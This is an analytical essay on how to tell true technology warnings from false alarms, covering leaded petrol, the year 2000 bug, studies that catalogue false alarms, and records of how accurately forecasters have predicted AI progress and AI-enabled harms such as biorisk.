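Kehoe regarded the lead in ordinary people's bodies as natural. In the 1960s the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this by measuring lead in seawater and in old layers of polar ice. He concluded that people had mistaken a typical level for a natural one, and that most of the lead came from pollution.

Later measurements support him. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives an estimated pre-industrial blood lead level of 0.016 micrograms per decilitre. An American survey from 1976 to 1980 found that 99.8% of young children had more than 5 micrograms per decilitre, over 300 times the pre-industrial estimate. Researchers therefore had almost no unexposed American children to use as a control group. They could only compare children who had a lot of lead with children who had even more, which shows the effect of the extra lead but not of the total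 exposure.

Doctors also wrongly assumed that a child poisoned by lead would have obvious symptoms. In the 1970s the official threshold for concern was 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, about the level at which symptoms such as clumsiness and abdominal pain appear, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues studied children who had no symptoms. They measured lead in teeth, which preserve a record of past exposure, and found that children with more lead had lower IQ scores, poorer language processing and worse behaviour at school. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence of IQ loss at low exposure to 1979.

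A study like this can't rule out every other explanation, since children with more lead in their bodies may also differ in family income or schooling. But researchers in several countries found the same pattern, and a 1990 meta-analysis of twelve later studies made coincidence unlikely.

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of the total damage. It estimates that 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre as young children, and that lead had lowered the population's IQ by a total of 824 million points. That is an average of 2.6 points per person, and 5.9 for people born between 1966 and 1970. These figures are inexact because nobody had measured blood lead in a representative sample before 1976, so McFarland and colleagues inferred earlier levels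 from petrol consumption. The total also includes lead from paint and pipes, although they consider petrol the main source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. The true total could be quite different, but it would have to be many times smaller for the harm to be minor.

Parents and teachers understandably missed the effect of leaded petrol, because nobody can look at a child with an IQ of 94 and tell that it would otherwise have been 100. But a small drop in everyone's IQ greatly changes the share of people with very high or very low scores. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70. If everyone loses 5.9 points, that share rises to about 5.4%. Even this increase could go unnoticed, because test publishers periodically reset the average to 100, and the children struggle at school years after breathing the lead.

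In February 1972, before Needleman's findings, the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limiting lead in petrol for health reasons, on the view that the law didn't require irrefutable evidence of harm. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* describes how hard it was to find scientists who would publicly support the proposal, which had few published studies behind it. Most of the exposure ended as leaded petrol disappeared. McFarland and colleagues estimate that 99% of Americans born between 1976 and 1980 had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre in early childhood, compared with 37% of those born a decade later and 1.4% of those born between 2011 and 2015.

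### Questions to ask about a quiet period

One way to test a claim that a harm was prevented is to look at what happened in the cases that nobody protected, after checking that they were really unprotected. If every case received some protection, as may have happened with critical systems in 2000, one can look for tests that people ran before the repairs. It also matters why the experts became less worried. If they found fewer faults than expected, the original warning was too high, however much repair work followed. But the warning may have been right if they lowered their estimate because people had fixed the faults.

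When people say that a harm is absent, the main question is how likely anyone would have been to detect it. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that a new fuel harms children, and researchers then report no harm. Assume that they never report harm that doesn't exist. The remaining probability of harm is:

(1 − chance of detection) / (2 − chance of detection)

Suppose a product has a 50% chance of being harmful, and a study finds no harm. If the study had a 90% chance of detecting real harm, the probability that the product is harmful falls to about 9%. If it had only a 10% chance, the probability falls to 47%, so the result is very weak evidence of safety. A sponsor's veto weakens the evidence in the same way as a bad instrument. If the sponsor would have blocked any unfavourable result, the public could not have learned of real harm from the study, and the probability should stay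 at 50%.

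## How often warnings are false alarms, and what distinguished the evidence

The year 2000 bug and leaded petrol are famous partly because they are extreme, so a tally of famous cases can't show how often warnings about technology are wrong. Several researchers have tried to be more systematic, but their lists disagree on whether false alarms are very rare, a bit less common than true warnings, or nearly universal.

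### Counting unnecessary regulation

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner that the European Environment Agency published in 2013, gives the lowest figure. The precautionary principle is the idea that governments may act against a suspected harm before anyone has proved it. Critics say this leads governments to regulate risks that don't exist. The agency's first volume on the subject covered only harms that governments had failed to prevent despite early warnings. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless regulation but found no suitable ones.

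To find false alarms, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They compiled 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm or overregulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if the authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk didn't exist.

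| Classification | Share of the 88 cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | About a third | Acid rain, which damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| "The jury is still out" | About a third | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation, too narrow a definition of risk, or a trade-off between risks | Most of the rest | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
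| Genuine false alarm | 4 cases | Saccharin |

The four genuine false alarms have little in common. American regulators required a warning label on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, through a mechanism that turned out not to matter in humans. They were also slow to allow food irradiation. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had more corn planted because it expected a crop disease to be as devastating as it had been the year before, but the disease was milder, probably because of the weather.

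The remaining case is swine flu. In January 1976 a new strain resembling the deadly flu of 1918 infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey, and one of them died. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, so President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated and some died as a result, but the epidemic never came. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. Hansen and Tickner still think it isn't obvious that the decision was wrong given what people knew, so a false alarm isn't always the result of bad reasoning.

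Four cases out of 88 is less than 5%, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. But the figure depends heavily on their definition, which excludes the scare over the MMR vaccine and autism because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Large studies found no link between the two, and the scare led British parents to vaccinate fewer children. Most people would call it a false alarm, and a very harmful one. Hansen and Tickner judged only about a third of the 88 cases to be real risks, so the share of false alarms in the ordinary sense could in principle be anything from 5% to about two thirds.

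Other researchers think even the "real risk" category is too generous. The chapter builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In a reply, *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the study's criteria could label a risk as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, the study had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. Such criteria might explain why so few false alarms turned up.

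Cox has a point, because the two possible verdicts require different standards of proof, and it is extremely difficult to show with high confidence that something is harmless. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category for things that probably don't cause cancer. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently, but they are confident that few are genuine false alarms.

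A more basic problem with using the figure as a base rate is that the 88 cases are a sample of complaints about warnings, not of warnings themselves. They show how often people who allege a false alarm can prove it to a sceptical reviewer. Such a list leaves out warnings that everybody accepts as correct, as well as mistaken ones that people quickly forgot.

Allan Mazur, a social scientist at Syracuse University, avoided much of this problem. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, explains that he examined 31 public controversies about health risks from 1948 to 1971. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had compiled the list by 1977, before the truth about many of them was clear. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, so 42% were false alarms. If the 31 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 59%. Mazur's book was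 one of the main sources for Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases, yet he counted more than three times as many mistaken warnings as they did.

### Histories of panic

Writers on media and the internet have compiled a different kind of catalogue, in which nearly every warning is wrong. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology, especially one that young people use. Thierer thinks these panics are driven by "threat inflation", elites' attempts to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. His examples include fears about online predators, lost privacy and cyberattacks.

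That definition is hard to apply without already knowing how big the threat is, as Thierer's treatment of cyberattacks shows. He criticised talk of a "digital Pearl Harbor", and the attacks that officials reported in 2026 were nothing like one, but they were a serious and growing harm. Someone who had dismissed the whole subject as panic in 2013 would have been right about the rhetoric but badly prepared for the attacks that followed.

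Ten years later, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, applied the idea to AI. Grady and Castro's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* describes a cycle in which people first trust a new technology, then panic about it, then fear it less as they use it, and finally move on. Its cases are printed books, recorded sound and film. Newspapers blamed novels for suicides, and in 1927 a physician in Heidelberg blamed jazz for tooth decay.

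Grady and Castro chose three technologies that people now regard as harmless, so their examples were bound to look like false alarms. They also dismiss some fears too quickly. They call musicians' worries about losing work to recordings unfounded, and they answer a similar fear about disco by noting that live music in the United States now earns far more than it did in the 1970s. That doesn't tell us what happened to cinema musicians when films gained sound. Grady and Castro concede that society often adapted to reduce the risks, in which case some of the harms were prevented rather than imaginary.

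They advise lawmakers to put off new laws aimed at generative AI until the last stage of the cycle, when the fear has passed. This would have been terrible advice about leaded petrol, because drivers got used to it within a few years, long before anyone had measured its effects on children.

In 1941 a paediatrician named Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Hardly anyone worries about radio dramas now, but the psychologist Amy Orben argues in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) that research didn't end this worry or the later ones about comics and television. In her account, people moved on to worrying about a newer technology. Researchers then started again from the beginning because they had no general theory to carry over, and politicians wanted answers before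 the researchers had any.

If Orben is right, a fear's disappearance is almost no evidence that it was mistaken. Its persistence is almost no evidence that it was correct either, since a fear can persist through a year in which it didn't come true. Simon and Altay note that the World Economic Forum's risk reports listed both misinformation and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" among potentially severe short-term risks in 2024 and 2025.

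Orben also discusses a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: by the time a technology's unwanted effects are obvious, so many people depend on it that it is hard to control. According to the University of Cambridge, Orben and a colleague later wrote in *Science* that research on digital harms is stuck in a "failing cycle" because it moves too slowly. Waiting for the panic to pass could therefore mean acting too late to do much.

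### Why the lists give no base rate for AI

Each of these catalogues can be accurate about every case and still mislead readers about how often warnings are false alarms. Suppose people issued 100 warnings, of which 60 were right and 40 were wrong. A historian of panics who writes about 20 of the wrong ones will list only false alarms, while an agency that investigates 20 correct warnings that were ignored will list none. The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* includes a chapter on lead in petrol because that case supports the agency's point, just as Grady and Castro wrote about jazz because it supported theirs.

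Mazur's 42% is the least bad of these numbers because someone else chose the cases. But the cases were health scares that had become public controversies, mostly from before the personal computer, and it isn't clear why a fear about a drug in 1960 should be comparable to a fear about chatbots. Fears about AI also differ too much from each other for it to make sense to apply 42% to both AI-assisted fraud and human extinction. None of these catalogues provides what a usable base rate would need, which is a list of warnings, with their dates and the size of the harm predicted, compiled before the outcomes were known.

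### What inflates warnings, and what suppresses them

If counting doesn't help much, it may help to ask who issued a warning and why.

James Vicary and Cambridge Analytica both boasted about techniques they were trying to sell, and their critics believed them. Critics are normally wary of a company's claims, but a boast about a sinister power is useful to both sides because it attracts customers and supports the critics' case against the company. The public then hears the claim from both sides and takes them for independent sources, though the critics are repeating the company's sales pitch.

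Other companies profit by selling protection. Thierer describes how, during the scare about online predators, firms that sold age-verification software tried to persuade lawmakers to make it compulsory, despite doubts that it worked. He also quotes the computer scientist Stefan Savage, who said the security industry sometimes plays "fast and loose" with numbers. Charities can have the same incentive. An American child-protection organisation repeatedly claimed that online images of child abuse were a $20 billion business, but could not produce any evidence for the figure.

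News organisations prefer frightening forecasts because people pay attention to them. Resources reports that Mazur nevertheless found hyped warnings no more or less likely to be valid than ones that received routine coverage. The tone of the headlines is therefore a poor reason to believe or dismiss a warning.

People tend to think that a message will influence others more than themselves, which also adds to fears about persuasion. W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in 1983. *Understanding the third-person perception*, a meta-analysis of 106 studies, found that the gap was robust, but scholars in *Another Point of View* debate the state of the research, including whether the effect is real.

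Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, tested whether people fear misinformation because they think others are easier to fool than they are. They asked about 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States how dangerous misinformation was, and how well they, their friends and family, and people in general could spot it. They also measured attitudes to technology and beliefs that the world is dangerous and that social problems have simple solutions. The best predictor of fear was this third-person effect, particularly a low opinion of distant strangers' ability to spot misinformation. In a second pair of surveys, more worried people were more willing to like and share alarming headlines about misinformation, which would help the fear spread.

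These are correlations, so reading alarming stories about how easily strangers are fooled might also make a person think less of them. More importantly, if nearly everybody thinks that other people are easier to fool, they may be overrating other people's gullibility or underrating their own. Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian research institute, found some evidence that people underrate their own. Weeks before an election, 73% of the people it surveyed had come across AI-generated campaign videos, and more than a third said that manipulated content had misled them at some point. Yet people tended to overrate their own ability to detect such videos and had little confidence in everyone else's.

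The effect may also be weaker for AI than for older media. *We Are Equally Vulnerable?* (Fu and Li, 2026) analysed 726 questionnaires and found that people thought AI-generated misinformation could easily influence them too. Still, the fears about subliminal advertising, psychographic targeting and election deepfakes were all about influence on other people's minds. Anyone worried about such a technology should at least ask whether it would work on them, and if not, why they expect it to work on their neighbours.

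People also have strong incentives to play risks down. Thierer quotes the economist Julian Simon's observation that many groups warn of shortages, while nobody has the same stake in convincing people that a resource's future is bright. That may be true of timber, but the Ethyl Corporation had an enormous stake in convincing people that leaded petrol was safe. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists, media experts and politicians to call on whenever someone linked their products to a hazard. Regulators have their own reasons for inaction, because once an agency admits that a harm exists, the public expects it to do something and the industry may accuse it of causing hysteria.

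People who don't work for a company can also have a stake. According to Utah Valley University (2026), people targeted by election deepfakes often argue that the fakes substantially changed the result, while the candidates who benefited tend to say the fakes hardly mattered.

### The charge of crying wolf

People who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe are often accused of raising false alarms. In making this charge, Grady and Castro point out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI could kill everyone, had predicted the singularity by 2021. They describe the singularity as the end of humanity, but the word usually means the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, which is a different forecast. They add that his non-profit received nearly $15 million from a single funder between 2016 and 2020. They also mention a 2023 open letter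 in which more than 25,000 people called for a pause in AI development. One of the signatories, Elon Musk, set up a rival AI company within a month.

The boy in the fable lost the villagers' trust because he himself had raised false alarms. Most of Grady and Castro's evidence concerns people other than those warning about AI, such as a fifteenth-century abbot who disliked printing and a bandleader who disliked the phonograph. Their mistakes show that people can overreact to new media, but are little evidence about the judgement of AI researchers. The missed date of 2021 does count against the person who gave it, but it is weak evidence about thousands of others. The letter doesn't count either way, because Grady and Castro published their criticism the same year, before most of the feared harms had time to occur.

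Grady and Castro expect the advocates to reply that this time is different, as worried people have always said. Whether that reply is special pleading depends on what difference they point to. In 1916 one campaigner told the British government that films were "more powerful" than bad books. Calling AI more powerful than earlier technologies is the same sort of argument and deserves about as much weight. But someone who says that AI systems can carry out a cyberattack is identifying a way of causing harm that was missing from the earlier cases.

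A better reply is that one should expect many false alarms when the stakes are high. Altay and Acerbi use the example of a smoke detector, which people set to go off too often because missing a fire is so much worse than being woken by burnt toast. The rule is:

take precautions if probability of harm × damage avoided > cost of precautions

If precautions would prevent damage worth 100 times their cost, they are worthwhile whenever the probability of that damage exceeds 1%. Someone who correctly gives each of 100 separate dangers a 2% chance will see about 98 of them never happen, without having made a mistake.

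This reply defends people who put the chance of disaster at 2%, but not those who said it was certain, though advocates sometimes use it to excuse confident predictions that failed. It also requires the burden of precautions to be small compared with the harm, and precautions can kill people, as the swine flu vaccinations showed. Because a large enough harm would justify precautions however far-fetched it was, the rule is useful only when there is some independent reason to believe the probability.

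False alarms also reduce trust, although perhaps less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be careful, with 80% of warnings coming true, or careless, with only 20% coming true. The listener should give the first warning a 50% chance of being right. If it is false, the chance that the forecaster is careful drops to 20%, and the next warning has a 32% chance of being right. After two false alarms, the figure is about 24%. It never falls below 20%, the careless forecaster's success rate. On these invented numbers, people should still check a warning after repeated false alarms if checking is easy and the possible loss is large.

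They should also check that the alarm was false. The Five Eyes' June warning about AI and hacking looked like a false alarm in October 2026, but no longer did by the end of November.

### Comparing the evidence in each case

The table below compares the cases on seven questions, using what people could have known in the year given. For leaded petrol, the evidence is the research that supposedly showed it was safe. "Scarce input removed" means that the technology eased a shortage that had previously held people back, and "older means" refers to whether people could already do about as much damage without the technology.

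| Case | Independently replicated | Feared outcome or proxy | Field evidence | Scarce input removed | Older means about as good | Interest of main source | Delay before harm shows | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal advertising, 1957 | No | Sales, but no data | None usable | No | Yes | Seller boasting | Minutes | False alarm |
| Psychographic targeting, 2018 | No | Proxy: purchases | On shopping, not votes | No | Yes | Seller boasting | Weeks | False alarm |
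| Election deepfakes, early 2024 | No | Proxy: realistic fakes | None on fakes | No | Yes | Mixed | Weeks | False alarm for 2024 |
| Chatbot persuasion, 2025 | Yes | Proxy: survey answers | Very little | Labour, but not attention | Partly | Mostly researchers | Weeks | Undecided |
| Sexual deepfakes, 2019 | No | Outcome | Yes | Partly: labour | Not in bulk | Specialist company | None | Grew |
| AI-assisted fraud, 2019 | No | Outcome | A few cases | Partly: labour | Partly | Mixed | Days to weeks | Arrived, size unknown |
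| AI-assisted cyberattacks, 2025 | Yes | Outcome | Some cases | Skilled labour | Not in bulk | Security agencies and firms | Days to months | Grew |
| Year 2000 bug, 1998 | Yes | Outcome | Tests on real systems | Not applicable | Not applicable | Repair firms | Known date | Partly prevented, partly false alarm |
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | No | Proxy: visible poisoning | None on the public | Not applicable | Not applicable | Manufacturer reassuring | Decades | Miss |

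Whether the technology removed the need for a scarce input best separates the real harms from the false alarms. In all three harms that arrived or grew, AI removed at least part of the need for labour. In the three false alarms, the scarce input was attention or persuasion, and the technology supplied neither. The column on older means largely reflects the same difference, so it isn't separate support. For example, if skilled labour limits hacking, older methods can't match the volume AI makes possible. Neither question applies to the year 2000 bug or leaded petrol, which harmed people without anyone trying to.

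Direct evidence of the feared outcome is also informative. By 2019 there were already thousands of pornographic deepfakes of real women and early reports of businesses that had lost money to them, but nobody could point to an election that a deepfake had swung. People who worried about elections had to reason from a proxy, usually how realistic the fakes looked. Proxies can mislead in either direction, since the researchers who declared leaded petrol safe also relied on one, visible poisoning. It therefore matters whether anybody has tested the link between the proxy and the harm.

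In 1957 there were no usable data on whether subliminal advertising worked on the public, and in 1925 there were none on how breathing lead from petrol affected people. A lack of field data therefore can't be used to distinguish a false alarm from a real danger that was missed. The two cases differed in how easy the data were to get. Broadcasters tested hidden messages within months and found no effect, while researchers took more than fifty years to produce convincing evidence that small amounts of lead lower children's IQ. When a quick test would settle a question, it is usually sensible to wait for the result before panicking, but a lack of evidence isn't reassuring when the harm would take decades to show.

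That makes delay important even though it distinguishes only one case in the table. In every other case, the harm would have appeared within months or by a known date. People who rely on a list of fast-acting harms will therefore be too confident that they would notice a slow one.

Sources with something to gain were involved in both the real dangers and the false alarms. Vicary exaggerated the power of the subliminal advertising he was selling, and Ethyl understated the danger of its leaded gasoline. Repair firms profited from fear of the year 2000 bug and were partly right. Security agencies and companies benefit from fear of hackers, and the attacks they warned about did happen. It seems reasonable to give an interested party's claims less weight, but not to assume they are false. The obvious exception is a claim that goes against the speaker's interest, such as Vicary's admission that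 he had hardly any data.

Mazur found that warnings were true more often when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or a campaign group. The early warnings about leaded petrol fit this pattern, since they came from professors. But a British government agency made some of the better forecasts about cyberattacks, and Resources cites Rachel Carson as a difficult case for the rule, because she wrote about the pesticide DDT as a journalist and citizen. Mazur also found that a warning was more likely to be true if it appeared on its own than amid a wave of other scares. This finding is hard to apply to AI, because warnings about AI now rarely appear on their own.

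Replication is also a poor guide to which warnings were false alarms. Nobody had independently replicated the main evidence in any of the three false alarms, but nobody had replicated Deeptrace's count of sexual deepfakes either. Several teams have confirmed that chatbots change people's answers in surveys, but we still don't know whether chatbots change elections.

All of these comparisons rest on very few cases. Without chatbots, the year 2000 bug and leaded petrol, there are three false alarms and three harms that arrived or grew. If a feature had nothing to do with the outcome but was present in three of the six cases, there would be a 10% chance that it appeared in all the false alarms and none of the harms, or the reverse. With seven unrelated features like this, there is a 52% chance that at least one would look like a perfect predictor.

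Hindsight makes the problem worse. In early 2024 an intelligent person could have argued that election deepfakes removed the need for a scarce input, the skill to make a convincing fake video. That argument is easy to reject now because we know that cheap fakes worked just as well. The outcomes are also open to dispute. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of political uses of AI in Taiwan and India, agrees that deceptive deepfakes were less common in 2024 than researchers had expected, but argues that the focus on deception hides many other uses and misuses. If one of those turns out to be serious, people may decide that forecasters in 2024 were right to worry about the technology but expected the wrong harm from it.

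A fairer test would use cases whose outcome nobody knows yet, such as chatbot persuasion. If a shortage of labour limits political persuasion, its effect on votes should grow as campaigns replace canvassers with chatbots. If the limit is a shortage of voters willing to listen, better and cheaper chatbots should make little difference.

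## How accurate forecasts about AI have been so far

Researchers have begun to record the probabilities people give before anyone knows the outcome, which catalogues of past scares lack. So far these records mostly cover what AI systems can do and include very few forecasts of the harm they cause. Someone who is good at predicting AI systems' test scores may be no better than anyone else at predicting harm.

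### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate geopolitical forecasts. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scores the 38 questions whose answers were known by then.

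Participants badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four results that later occurred. The first three are scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
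| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scored as yes-or-no predictions, these four forecasts give the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The four errors are related, because language models improved at all four tasks for much the same reasons. Anyone who underrated the models in 2022 was likely to get all four questions wrong.

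The experts predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, but across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. One reason may be that the experts expected faster progress in other technologies too. The median expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Because optimism about technology made forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate, the AI results are only weak evidence that the experts understood their subject better.

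Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

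The institute also found that the more accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about human extinction. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. A weak relationship could have gone unnoticed, because with 169 people a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly. Still, neither side of the argument about extinction can use the tournament to claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

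### Forecasts since 2025

People who followed AI closely did much better at predicting AI progress in 2025. AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly recruited through its newsletter and social media, to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results.

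| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
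| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Some respondents also gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the answer. For the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges did contain it, close to the ideal of 80%, but for revenue only 58% did. These percentages are less reliable than they appear, because the forecasts of 150 people answering the same question are all tested against a single outcome. Part of the error on revenue came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Epoch AI calculates that even with a correct starting figure and the fastest growth respondents commonly assumed, the forecast would have been $19.2 billion, still far too low.

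The FrontierMath forecasts also show how respondents reacted to news. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, so respondents overreacted slightly but became much more accurate.

The institute is now building a longer record with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has repeatedly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Many of the questions concern 2030 or later, but one forecast for the end of 2026 was nearly reached before the survey closed. Respondents predicted how long a software task the best model would be able to complete 80% of the time. METR, an organisation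 that tests AI systems, measures this length by the time a human expert would need for the task. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster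 in 2047. Over nine months, both groups also raised their forecasts of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Forecasters have revised their AGI timelines in both directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, three researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their expected dates for AGI later during 2025, and in 2026 two of them moved theirs earlier again.

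Anyone scoring the LEAP panel's forecasts will need to read the questions closely. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, points out that the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict what the panel would say about AI progress, then reported the answers as probabilities of the progress itself. If everyone were certain that progress would be moderate but also certain that 30% of the panel would call it rapid, they would all answer 30%, even though they saw no chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

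### Forecasts of harm

Hardly any forecasts of harm from AI can be scored, apart from the British government's assessments of cyberattacks. Most warnings about the 2024 elections were too vague. Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three, which gives these forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% to every question. The forecast for a fourth category, persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped that category. These are forecasts about capability rather than harm, since a company can raise its rating without anyone having been hurt.

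A conditional forecast estimates how likely a harm would be if AI could do a particular thing. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. When the experts assumed that AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the median rose to 1.5%. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) used conditional questions to explore how faster AI progress might affect society, but surveyed only eight experts and ten superforecasters.

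The two estimates of epidemic risk also reveal something about when the experts expected this capability. If p is the chance that AI would have it by early 2026, the date the question specified, then:

overall risk = p × risk with the capability + (1 − p) × risk without it

If the overall risk is 0.3% and the risk given the capability is 1.5%, the capability has at most a 20% chance of arriving, because any higher chance would make the risk without it negative. Medians from a group needn't fit together exactly, but a single person who gave both answers must have thought the capability unlikely to arrive so soon.

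Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Anyone who accepted the median answers should then have raised their estimate of the risk to about 1.5%.

It isn't clear that forecasters changed their minds. Later in 2025 the institute surveyed 77 experts and superforecasters for a different study, and their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two groups weren't the same, so this doesn't prove that anyone ignored their own earlier answer. But people may also stop finding a test impressive once a model passes it. If so, conditional forecasts would give poor warning, because forecasters would explain the evidence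 away when it arrived.

The participants in the first study also thought prevention could work. In another scenario, where AI gave half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory ability, the experts' median estimate of the risk rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

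The later survey produced one of the few harm-related forecasts that anyone has checked against an experiment. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the results with forecasts made beforehand in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

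| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups of novices were about the same size, roughly five people succeeded without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the margin of error is seven or eight percentage points, so AI might still have nearly doubled the success rate, but a rise of 15 points, the gap between the overall medians, is very unlikely. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but the differences between groups of forecasters weren't statistically significant.

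After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It was 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. They expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A repeat would therefore test how well they had corrected their forecasts.

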